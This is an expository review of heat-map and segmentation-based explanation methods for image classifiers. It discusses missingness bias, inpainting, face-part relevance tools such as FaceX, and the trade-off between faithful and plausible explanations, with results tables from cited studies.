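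Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. In the procedure above, this bias would look like a suppressor, because predictions get worse but don't shift to match any new backdrop. Average or random colours had much the same effect as black. Blurring caused less bias, but left many objects recognisable.

The bias also affects LIME, which works by covering patches. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the top patches for different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen patches would.

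A vision transformer offers a cleaner test, because one can delete a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. If the token is deleted before the first attention layer, the other tokens hold no information about that patch. The small transformer that Jain and colleagues tested this way mostly kept its original predictions or gave related ones. Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half the patches missing also reduced the bias, but the retrained network may use the wall differently from the original.

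Transformers are not immune if the patches are merely black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels "tumor". After they masked patches away from the tumour, the label became "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by how far masking shifts the overall mix of predictions:

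bias = Σ q · ln(q / p)

For each class, p is the share of predictions it receives on the original pictures, and q is its share on the masked ones. The bias is zero if masking leaves these shares unchanged. With two classes, if "tumor" falls from p = 50% to q = 10%, the bias is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37.

Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its class scores so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. With two classes, the adjustment has only six numbers to learn, so fitting it takes little computation. But fitting it to images in which only the background is masked could also cancel a real effect of the background. Fitting it with random masks reduces that risk.

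### Grey fill, inpainting and generative editing

Inpainting uses a second model to fill a hole in an image with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) compared it with simpler fills by removing the bird from 1,000 photographs and testing whether a classifier could identify the species.

| What replaced the bird | Still classified correctly |
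|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur and grey leave the bird's outline visible, which may explain some of the correct answers. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but that doesn't make it the best fill, since the noise itself may confuse the classifier.

Covering parts of an image with grey can also exaggerate the importance of the background. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car. It fell to 0.003 when grey patches covered much of the surroundings but left the car visible. Taken literally, these numbers would mean the surroundings mattered more than the car.

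Inpainting has the opposite weakness when the whole background is missing. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and used an inpainter to fill in the rest, it added feathers and beaks, which are evidence for a bird. Newer image generators may do better, but using a real background from another photograph avoids the problem.

A realistic fill may also hide a suppressor. A strong inpainter matches the texture around the hole, as *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) describes, and will probably match the brightness too. If it replaces a dark piece of wall with another, a network that uses the wall to correct for lighting will work as before. The unchanged prediction would then wrongly suggest that the wall was marked only because of an artefact of the explanation method.

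Generative editors, which change a picture according to a written instruction, could remove glasses or replace a hairstyle. But each editor fills the edited region in its own way and may also alter other parts of the picture. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) describes both risks. In its tests of 19 vision-language models, the main differences between people and models remained when an inpainter of a different design was used, which suggests that they did not come from one generator's way of filling holes. Someone testing a face classifier could likewise compare two generators, and could undo unwanted changes by copying back the original pixels outside the edited region. Glasses would still be difficult, because the editor has to invent whatever the frame or glare was hiding, and a slightly narrower eye could change the apparent expression.

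The backdrop-only classifier has a related problem, because the hole left by the patient keeps the patient's outline. Patients in pain might hunch their shoulders, for example. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) points out that a retrained classifier can learn the class from the mask, and that perfect inpainting would add class information to the filled area. Covering every patient with the same large box would hide the posture. If the boxes have to differ, training another classifier on the boxes alone would show how much they reveal, as it did for Bissoto and colleagues' skin images.

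### Hair, outlines and duplicate evidence

Hair is harder to swap than a wall because it forms part of the outline of the head. A new fringe can cover the brows, and a new hairline changes the apparent height of the forehead. If the prediction changes, the cause could be the hair, the outline or the newly hidden skin. Recolouring the hair keeps the outline, while exchanging hair between people with similar hairlines changes texture with less effect on shape. If these smaller edits don't affect the score but a swap that changes the fringe or hairline does, the outline or the covered skin is a likely cause.

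An unchanged prediction can mislead too. Suppose that both a pillow and a hospital gown indicate pain, and the network's score is the larger of two values:

S = max(pillow, gown)

If both values are 1, removing only the pillow or only the gown leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Testing one region at a time would therefore suggest that the network uses neither.

Removing regions together as well as one at a time solves this, but the number of tests grows quickly. A face parser with 19 regions gives 171 pairs and more than half a million combinations. It is more practical to start with the regions the heat map marks and those likely to carry the same information, such as hair and hats.

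### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check explanation methods on artificial pictures for which they know, or can measure, what the network uses. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) used computer-drawn bird silhouettes made of six parts, such as beak, wings and tail. They defined the true importance of a part as the drop in the network's score when they removed that part. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, so removing a wing did not produce an unfamiliar kind of picture.

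The table compares the measured scores of six methods. Similarity is 1 for a perfect match. The AUC measures how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
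| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |

LIME came first by one measure and last by the other. Its superpixels easily separate a silhouette from an empty background, which helps its AUC, but it often credited the wrong parts of the bird. No method came close to a perfect similarity. Duplicate evidence is a problem for this test too, since two parts that could replace each other would both get a true importance of zero, and a method that shared the credit between them would lose points.

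These silhouettes had no background that could mislead the network. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested that possibility with pictures of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced pictures, every object appeared equally often on every background, while in the imbalanced ones, certain objects tended to appear on certain backgrounds. The table gives the share of relevance inside the object, averaged over five training runs.

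| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Gradient times input | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |

For the convolutional network, all three methods responded strongly when the background became a useful shortcut. The transformer put about 30% of its relevance outside the object even when the background was unrelated to the label. A share of 0.7 inside the object would therefore suggest a problem in this convolutional network but be normal for this transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the transformer can draw on any patch. They didn't swap backgrounds after training, so their results don't show whether the transformer actually used the background.

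### Can a heat map reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

To use the swap test, someone must already suspect the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether explanations can raise that suspicion. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, examine knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave one class a telltale text tag, striped pattern or blurred background.

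To confirm that a network relied on the sign, they added it to pictures the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the sign. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did. The same test would work for the pillow, by pasting one into photographs labelled "no pain" and counting how many switch to "pain".

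When the tag was in the picture, heat maps of networks that relied on it usually marked it, but many maps of normal networks did too, so a marked tag was weak evidence of a shortcut. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched an ideal map of the tag slightly better in networks that ignored it (0.76) than in those that relied on it (0.71), where 1 means identical. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

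A heat map cannot mark the tag if no picture in the inspection set contains it. The maps of spurious and normal networks still differed somewhat in that case, but a person with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a spurious signal, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. Heat maps lowered this to 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people of possible shortcuts. Only people who had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

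### An agent that looks for shortcuts

Li and colleagues built an agent that uses a language model to propose attributes to test, so a person doesn't have to suspect one first. If the tested model's scores don't differ as predicted between pictures with and without an attribute, the agent revises its explanation and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 constructed models with 18 types of dependence. Each combined an object detector with an attribute detector and lowered its score if the attribute was missing. For models with a strong dependence, a language model given the right answer rated the agent's description above those of simpler systems in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

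The agent also did poorly with duplicate evidence. It found both attributes in 80% of models that required two at once, but in only 20% of models for which either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. There were only five models of each kind. In all the constructed models, attributes raise the score, so the benchmark contains no suppressors like the wall in the lighting example. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent depends on the quality of its generated pictures and may favour explanations familiar to the language model.

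### Masks that the network learns

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, build the covering of regions into the classifier. One network produces a mask M, with values near 1 for pixels to keep and near 0 for pixels to hide. A second network then classifies both the original picture x and a masked version:

masked picture = M · x + (1 − M) · N

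N is random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as x. Because the classifier is exposed to such noise throughout training, it is less likely to misclassify a covered region as a crossword puzzle. The masks keep about half of each picture.

The team tested the method by pasting ImageNet objects onto ten scenes, such as a desert and a city. Accuracy on these images was 60.0% with masks, compared with 57.2% for an ordinary network. On normal photographs, the masks lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 68.0%, a loss about as large as the gain on swapped backgrounds.

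Formby and colleagues stress that a mask shows enough evidence for a prediction, but that this may not be all the evidence the network would use on the full picture. If the masked and original pictures get different labels, something outside the mask probably mattered, and a person should look more closely. If the labels match, the hidden region may still contain duplicate evidence.

The masks may also leak information in two ways. The mask generator receives the entire picture, so it could encode the background's class in the shape of the mask. The noise keeps the picture's average brightness, so a hidden wall can still contribute to a lighting correction. The method requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain why a network already in use marked the wall.

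## What does segmentation add if it only names the marked parts?

The mildest use of segmentation doesn't change the classifier, the photograph or the heat map. A face parser outlines the hair, eyes, glasses and other parts, and software calculates how much of the heat map's relevance falls on each one. Relevance on a wall behind the person is still reported, under "background". A developer can then compare these amounts across thousands of heat maps instead of forming an impression from a few.

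### FaceX step by step

FaceX, the tool by Sarridis and colleagues, does this for classifiers that predict attributes such as gender or age from a face. It summarises a whole set of test photographs in five steps.

1. Divide each photograph into 19 regions: skin, nose, mouth, two lips, two brows, two eyes, two ears, hair, neck, eyeglasses, earrings, necklace, hat, clothing and background.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM map and scale its values to run from 0 to 1.
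3. Calculate the mean relevance of each region in each photograph.
4. Average that mean over all the photographs in which the region appears.
5. Colour a schematic drawing of a face by these averages.

The calculation in step 3 is

mean relevance = Σ (G · M) / Σ M

where G is a pixel's Grad-CAM score, M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and both sums run over the whole photograph.

Step 4 matters for accessories. Suppose glasses appear in 100 of 1,000 photographs and have a mean relevance of 0.5 in those 100. FaceX reports 0.5, whereas an average over all 1,000 would be 0.05. The higher figure better represents a rare accessory, but readers need to know that it describes only a tenth of the photographs.

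FaceX also cuts every photograph into small squares and, for each region, shows the squares with the most relevance on that region. These give some idea of what mattered within the region. In one test, Sarridis and colleagues trained a gender classifier on photographs in which gender and race almost always went together. FaceX highlighted the skin, and the squares it showed came mostly from photographs of dark-skinned people. A person still has to interpret the squares, and may notice skin colour but miss a difference in lighting.

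### Tests on deliberately biased classifiers

For their main tests, Sarridis and colleagues selected photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, so that one attribute matched the label 99% of the time. In one selection, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. They trained a classifier on each selection, tested it on photographs without this link, and ranked the 19 regions by mean relevance. The table shows the rank of the region belonging to the linked attribute.

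| Linked attribute | Gender classifier | Age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |
| Smiling | 1 | 1 |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |

The average rank is 2.25. If FaceX ordered the regions at random, a single region would rank 10th on average.

When two attributes matched the label, the region for one ranked 1.25 on average and the region for the other ranked 6.67. Both regions were among the top three in only 4 of 12 experiments. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that a classifier often learns the easier attribute and gains little from the other, so the second region's low rank may be correct.

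Sarridis and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no independent proof of what each classifier used. The glasses may have ranked only sixth for gender because few training photographs showed them. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is another possible reason, since the eyes, brows and nose ranked highest and all lie next to the glasses. They recommend enlarging test photographs to about 512 by 512 pixels where the network allows it. In a typical ResNet, this gives a grid of 16 by 16 cells instead of 7 by 7.

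The ranks are easier to judge when compared with those of classifiers without a planted link. The paper includes two such gender classifiers, one trained on unmodified CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset balanced by gender and race.

| Region | Planted link | Ordinary CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Lips | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Earrings | 5 | 6 | 4 |

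Hair rose from 18th to 3rd in the ranking, which is good evidence that FaceX detected the planted link. The evidence for earrings is less convincing, because they ranked higher in the FairFace classifier than in the one trained to associate earrings with gender. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a classifier uses a shortcut without a comparison or a swap test.

FaceX may be most useful for comparing two versions of one classifier on the same photographs. Sarridis and colleagues used a bias-reduction method to retrain a gender classifier that had relied on blond hair, and the relevance of the hair and brows then fell markedly.

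### Total or mean relevance?

FaceX averages the relevance in each part, but other researchers may add it up. Suppose the hair covers 12,000 pixels with a total relevance of 2,400, and one eye covers 400 pixels with a total of 240.

| Part | Pixels | Total relevance | Mean relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 12,000 | 2,400 | 0.20 |
| Eye | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |

The hair's total relevance is ten times the eye's, but its mean relevance is a third of the eye's. The total measures how much of the relevance lies on a part, and the mean measures how strongly the map marks a typical pixel there.

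The pixel scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline, so the total for hair is the hair's contribution to that difference. Grad-CAM scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 don't add up to a difference in output, so the mean suits FaceX better.

The mean can mislead for very small parts. In a photograph 512 pixels wide, a cell of a 16 by 16 grid covers 1,024 pixels. An earring of 300 pixels may fit inside one cell, and its mean then depends largely on the ear and cheek around it. This could be one reason earrings ranked high even in the FairFace classifier.

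A cutoff can also change the comparison. In one of the face recognition networks that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested, hair had about eight times as many activated pixels as eyeglasses (7.5% against 0.95%). Among the strongest 0.01% of pixels, hair had only 1.6 times as many. If a report gives each part's area, total and mean, along with any cutoff, readers can check whether a ranking depends on these choices.

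### Do skin and hair really dominate?

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) report relevance by part without giving each part's area. They asked image generators from Google and OpenAI to alter AI-generated faces to look "gay" or "straight". Classifiers told the two sets apart with 83 to 88% accuracy, so the generators had applied systematic stereotypes. The study doesn't show that real people's orientation is visible in their faces.

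To find out which features differed, the team trained another classifier on the altered faces and explained it with integrated gradients. A face parser divided the relevance among eight parts, five of which are in the table.

| Altered faces | Skin | Hair | Neck | Mouth | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, "gay" | 0.354 | 0.487 | 0.093 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Women, "straight" | 0.367 | 0.485 | 0.085 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
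| Men, "gay" | 0.521 | 0.272 | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Men, "straight" | 0.584 | 0.220 | 0.113 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that skin and hair contribute most. The scores for the eight parts add up to 1 in each row, but the paper doesn't explain whether they come from totals or means. If they are totals, skin and hair may lead mainly because they are large.

Across all the "gay" images combined, hair has 130 times the score of the eyes. Suppose hair covers 35% of the area of the eight parts and the eyes cover 0.5%. If the scores are totals, dividing each score by the part's area gives 0.97 for hair and 0.52 for the eyes. Hair would still lead, but by less than a factor of two, and its relevance would be about what an even spread would give it.

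The difference between women and men has the same problem. Datta and colleagues link the high score for women's hair to a stereotype about lesbians and short hair, but women's hair has almost the same score in the "gay" and "straight" images. If the women in these pictures have more hair than the men, their hair would get a higher total even without any stereotype.

The mouth received less than 1% of the relevance, but expression probably helped the classifiers. In a subset of the images from OpenAI's model, mouths were measurably wider and more open in the "gay" versions. When the team kept only faces with fairly neutral mouths, classifiers separated the two sets with 72% accuracy, compared with 87 to 88% for all images from that model. A smile also moves the cheeks, which the parser counts as skin.

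The table has no row for the background, but a separate experiment gives better evidence about it. Accuracy was still 85% after the team cropped the pictures to the face.

*Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains models that diagnose depression from video, also reports scores for parts such as the mouth, nose and brows. It discards any relevance outside the chosen regions, so the scores no longer add up to the model's output. A row for "everything else" would keep that relevance visible.

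### Growing an explanation from segments

The methods described so far score pixels first and sort them into parts afterwards. XRAI, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses segments to decide which areas to mark. It first computes integrated gradients for every pixel and cuts the picture into overlapping segments at six levels of detail. It widens each segment by five pixels because relevance often lies on both sides of an edge.

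XRAI then builds the explanation one segment at a time. It picks the segment with the highest mean relevance and repeats this for the remaining area until it has covered the picture. The order in which it picks the segments is their ranking. In the example above, XRAI would pick the eye, with a mean of 0.60, before the hair, with 0.20.

Adding up relevance within a segment lets positive and negative scores cancel. In the earlier photograph of a cat and a dog, individual pixels on the dog may have positive scores for "cat", but the dog as a whole has a negative one. Cancelling removes much of the scattered noise in a pixel map, but it can also hide a real effect if one half of a segment supports the label and the other half counts against it.

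Kapishnikov and colleagues evaluated XRAI with the same blurring test they used to compare baselines. On ResNet-50, XRAI scored 0.749, about level with Grad-CAM (0.760) and far above integrated gradients with black and white baselines (0.575). On a second network, it scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM (0.720 against 0.703). XRAI had a clearer lead over Grad-CAM in locating objects (an AUC of 0.836 against 0.742), but that test assumes that the relevant pixels are on the object.

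### LIME with recognisable objects

LIME's ordinary superpixels may combine part of a brow with part of the hair. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces them with segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model that outlines objects and their parts. The paper's method, DSEG-LIME, drops segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a hierarchy where, for example, a door belongs to a car. It then assigns any leftover area to the nearest segment and runs LIME as usual.

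The team compared SAM with four older segmentation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. They checked how often the label changed when they removed the marked segments, and how often it stayed the same when they kept only those segments. They also asked 87 online workers to rate explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5.

| Source of segments | Label changes without them | Label stays with only them | Average rating |
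|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |

SAM has a large lead in the removal test but does no better than Watershed when only the marked segments remain. Its explanations were larger, at 0.17 on the team's size measure compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others. Removing more of a picture makes its label more likely to change, so size may account for some of the lead. The workers rated how well the explanations fitted their intuitive understanding, so the ratings measure plausibility.

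Recognisable objects may be too coarse as segments for faces. DSEG-LIME starts at the top of its hierarchy, where one segment may contain a whole person, including hair and clothes. An explanation that marks "person" can't show whether the brows or the hair mattered. A second round can split important segments into smaller ones, but the main tests used only the first round. Knab and colleagues also warn that older segmentation methods may work better where recognising meaningful features requires specialist knowledge, as it might in a medical image.

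### Which object influenced an answer?

Vision-language models answer in sentences, so there may be no class score to explain. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compares the sentences instead. PixelSHAP finds and outlines the objects in a picture, hides different combinations of them, and asks the model the same question each time. A separate model converts the answers into lists of numbers to measure how much each one differs from the original answer. PixelSHAP then uses these differences to estimate a Shapley value for each object.

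For the test, GPT-4o wrote questions about everyday photographs and named the object needed to answer each one. The table shows how often PixelSHAP ranked that object first. Goldshmidt hid each object by covering its exact outline, the whole box around it, or the box except for any other objects inside.

| Model | Exact outline | Whole box | Box with other objects visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
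| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |

Choosing the most central object would have been right 37.5% of the time, and choosing the largest 22.7%. Goldshmidt attributes the weaker results for exact outlines to the silhouette they leave, from which a model may still recognise the object. A whole box hides the silhouette but often covers a neighbouring object too. A more precise face mask may therefore hide a face part less well, since a glasses-shaped hole still indicates glasses.

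The percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o's choice of object, which may differ from what the model being explained used. If a model predicted "surfboard" from the sea, a faithful explanation would mark the sea and lose points. PixelSHAP scores only the objects its detector finds, so a plain wall or the lighting might receive no score.

Researchers are still developing methods of this kind. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) explains vision-language models that reason before they answer. It groups similar image patches into 16 to 128 regions without a separate segmentation model.

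### What a face parser can't name

A report by part can only use the names in the parser's label set. The 19 classes in FaceX include eyeglasses but not glare, so relevance on a reflection counts as "eyeglasses". A pillow and the wall both count as "background". *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses a parser with only 11 classes, none of them for glasses. A developer who wants to measure glare has to label it separately, perhaps by looking for very bright pixels inside the glasses.

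Misplaced borders also cause errors, especially where loose hair crosses the forehead. Suppose a brow measures 40 by 10 pixels and the parser places the edge of a fringe two pixels too low. It then assigns 80 of the brow's 400 pixels to the hair, and the brow may lose 20% of its total relevance. If the brow's mean relevance is 0.6, the mean for the hair in the earlier example rises only from 0.200 to 0.203. Totals for small parts therefore need the most caution. Moving the borders by a few pixels and repeating the calculation would show how much the result depends on them.

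Coarse grids make this worse. The 2026 study of facial correspondence reduces its parsed faces to a 28 by 28 grid of patches and gives each patch the label that covers most of it, so a patch that is 60% hair and 40% brow is labelled hair.

The segmentation model may also rely on context. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, studied models that outline or locate objects. For each internal feature, they measured the share of its positive relevance that fell outside the object. One model used a hurdle to help outline a horse.

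The team also tested whether such features affected the results. An object detector found a frisbee next to a dog but missed it once they painted out the dog. Turning off features that respond to people also affected surfboard detection more than turning off surfboard features affected person detection. This fits the training data, where 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard.

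These interventions used an object detector, but a face parser trained mostly on portraits could be similarly biased toward labeling hair above every forehead and two eyes behind every pair of glasses. It would be least reliable for unusual pictures, such as a patient with a bandaged head. A wrong label could hide a shortcut that the heat map had marked correctly.

### Do named parts help people?

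An explanation might help people understand a model well enough to predict its output, learn when to trust it, or notice a fault, such as reliance on a pillow. Improvement in one of these abilities doesn't guarantee improvement in the others.

Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, tested the first two with 280 people in seven groups. One group saw no explanation, three saw maps from LIME, SHAP or a gradient method, and three saw action units as text, as outlines around the relevant parts of the face, or as both. After seeing examples of correct and incorrect predictions, each person judged 28 new photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. For each photograph, they named the emotion and guessed the model's prediction.

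The team measured understanding by how often people correctly guessed the model's answer. They counted trust as appropriate if a person gave the same answer to both questions when the model was right and different answers when it was wrong. The table shows which explanations did significantly better than no explanation.

| Explanation | Better understanding | More appropriate trust |
|---|---|---|
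| LIME, SHAP or gradient map | no | no |
| Action units, drawing only | no | yes |
| Action units, text only | yes | yes |
| Action units, text and drawing | yes | yes |

The drawing could improve trust without improving understanding because of how the study defines trust. If the model labels an angry face "happy" and a person expected it to answer "sad", the person guessed the model's answer wrongly but still gets credit for appropriate trust, because they expected an error. People's own ratings of their trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups.

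The action units came from a second network, attached to the emotion classifier, which detected which facial movements were present but didn't score their relevance to the classifier's decision. The classifier may have used other evidence, such as the hair, which this kind of explanation would never include. The result supports describing facial movements in words, but it doesn't show that a list of relevant face parts would work as well.

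*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains its results with drawings instead of words. The system identifies action units, locates them with heat maps, then draws the important lines of the face in a few strokes. In interviews, 19 people generally found heat maps without the photograph unhelpful, while the sketches drew attention to details such as wrinkles around the nose.

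In a larger study, 176 people saw photographs, heat maps or sketches for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, then chose one of six expressions and up to three action units. People chose the AI's label more often with sketches than with heat maps, and they recalled more of the action units. They also recalled more with sketches than with heat maps combined with the photograph when they had more than 33 milliseconds.

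These results concern how quickly people can read an expression. At the shortest display times, a simple outline of the face also worked better than the photograph, although its lines came from facial landmarks and were unrelated to what the classifier relied on. Zhang and colleagues note that they asked people what expression the picture conveyed, not what the model would output.

A clear sketch could make a wrong prediction more convincing. For most of the drawing process, the system adjusts the strokes to match both the photograph and the predicted label. If the classifier mistakes a grimace for a smile, the sketch may look happier than the face. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a rationalisation, not an account of the model's inner workings.

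They also tested sketches of skin lesions in interviews with ten people without medical training. Some found that the lines helped them judge asymmetry and irregular borders, but the extra detail took longer to understand. The team didn't measure whether sketches help people find a model's errors.

Neither study gave people relevance scores by face part or tested whether they could catch a classifier that used hair or background as a shortcut. The closest evidence is a dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people clearly rejected a faulty classifier only if they had been warned about shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts. Naming the marked parts may therefore help people who already know to look for shortcuts.

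## What is lost if relevance outside the face is hidden?

Software can also use a face parser's labels to filter a finished heat map, deleting the relevance on hair, walls and clothes so that only the relevance on the face is shown. The classifier still receives the whole photograph and returns the same score. The filter hides how much relevance hair and background received, which FaceX reports.

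If the software also rescales the remaining scores so that they add up to 1, the new score of a pixel is

filtered Rᵢ = Mᵢ · Rᵢ / Σⱼ Mⱼ · Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is the original relevance and Mᵢ is 1 inside the chosen face parts and 0 elsewhere.

### Reasons to show less

A nurse may ask which part of a patient's face contributed most to the label "pain", and red patches on the wall don't help to answer that. Finzel (2024), in *Human-Centered Explanations*, draws lessons from a three-year project on medical image classifiers, including some for facial expressions of pain. Relevance usually spreads over every pixel, although only a few pixels matter much for the result. Finzel argues that good explanations are selective, and lists hiding irrelevant information as one way to make them so.

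How much to leave out depends on the reader. According to Finzel, experts mostly look for structures they already know, so highlights or a short summary may be enough for them. Novices need more detail because they are still learning what distinguishes the classes. Developers need to find out how a model behaves on the data. Finzel bases this on psychological research and the project's experience, but did not test filtered maps on readers.

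The best experimental evidence for selective explanations comes from text. In *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. The team chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. LIME highlighted the ten most influential words in each review. In the selective version, a small model predicted which of these words people would consider relevant, and the software greyed out the others.

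With randomly chosen reviews, greying out raised people's accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced the share of the AI's wrong answers they accepted from 44.4% to 31.5%. An earlier study with 20 fixed reviews and a repeat with the same 20 found no significant gain.

The gain probably arose because many of the greyed-out words had misled the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. Greying out words helps people who can judge the case themselves, as a nurse can judge a face, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust the classifier with patients nobody is watching. The greyed-out words stayed on the screen, and Lai and colleagues warn that hiding them completely would make the explanation less faithful.

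An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible. But the highlights wouldn't show how the model reached its answer.

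Research on how people select explanations doesn't clearly support hiding the wall either. Lai and colleagues cite findings that people tend to mention what was unusual. Someone explaining a car crash, for example, will mention a sudden lane change before an ordinary motorway speed. A pain classifier's reliance on the wall is unusual in the same way. For debugging, Lai and colleagues suggest emphasising the features that a model unexpectedly used, so a good short explanation for a developer might show only the wall.

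### Two networks with the same filtered map

Suppose one network relies mostly on the wall and another mostly on the face, and their heat maps show this correctly. The table gives each region's share of the relevance before and after a filter removes background and hair.

| Region | Wall network | Filtered | Face network | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.55 | hidden | 0.03 | hidden |
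| Hair | 0.25 | hidden | 0.02 | hidden |
| Eyes | 0.12 | 60% | 0.57 | 60% |
| Mouth | 0.08 | 40% | 0.38 | 40% |

After filtering, only 0.20 of the wall network's relevance remains, so the eyes get 0.12/0.20 = 60% and the mouth gets 40%. The face network ends up with the same percentages. Because the filter preserves the ratio between eyes and mouth, the nurse gets a correct answer for both networks. But the filtered results no longer show that the face accounted for 20% of the relevance in one network and 95% in the other.

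Leaving out the rescaling may not help much. If the software gives its strongest colour to the highest score in each map, the eyes turn bright red whether they score 0.12 or 0.57.

Hiding weak pixels wherever they are can have the same result, though it seems fairer. If the wall covers 30,000 pixels and the eyes cover 400, an average wall pixel has a relevance of 0.000018 and an average eye pixel has 0.0003. A cutoff of 0.0001 would then remove the wall and keep the eyes, even though the wall has more than four times as much relevance in total.

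Filtering is especially risky for the experts who, in Finzel's account, check a model by looking for familiar structures. A filtered map marks only face parts that somebody approved in advance, so even a network with random weights would pass the check.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the filter makes the wall network's map more plausible and less faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people want an explanation to understand a decision process, even when the decision is correct, rather than to be persuaded by it. It therefore calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations "an ethical issue". A caption such as "relevance within the face only" would reduce the problem, because the map would then correctly answer a narrower question.

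### When the scores have to add up

Filtering breaks the sum that integrated gradients are designed to preserve. Suppose the scores for the wall network should add up to 2.0. The background then contributes 1.10, the hair 0.50, the eyes 0.24 and the mouth 0.16. After filtering, the visible scores add up to only 0.40, leaving 1.60 unaccounted for.

Rescaling the visible scores to restore the sum of 2.0 gives the eyes 1.20 and the mouth 0.80, both five times too large. If the network is linear, replacing the eyes with the baseline lowers the output by 0.24, but a reader of the rescaled map would expect a drop of 1.20. Rescaling LRP scores has the same effect.

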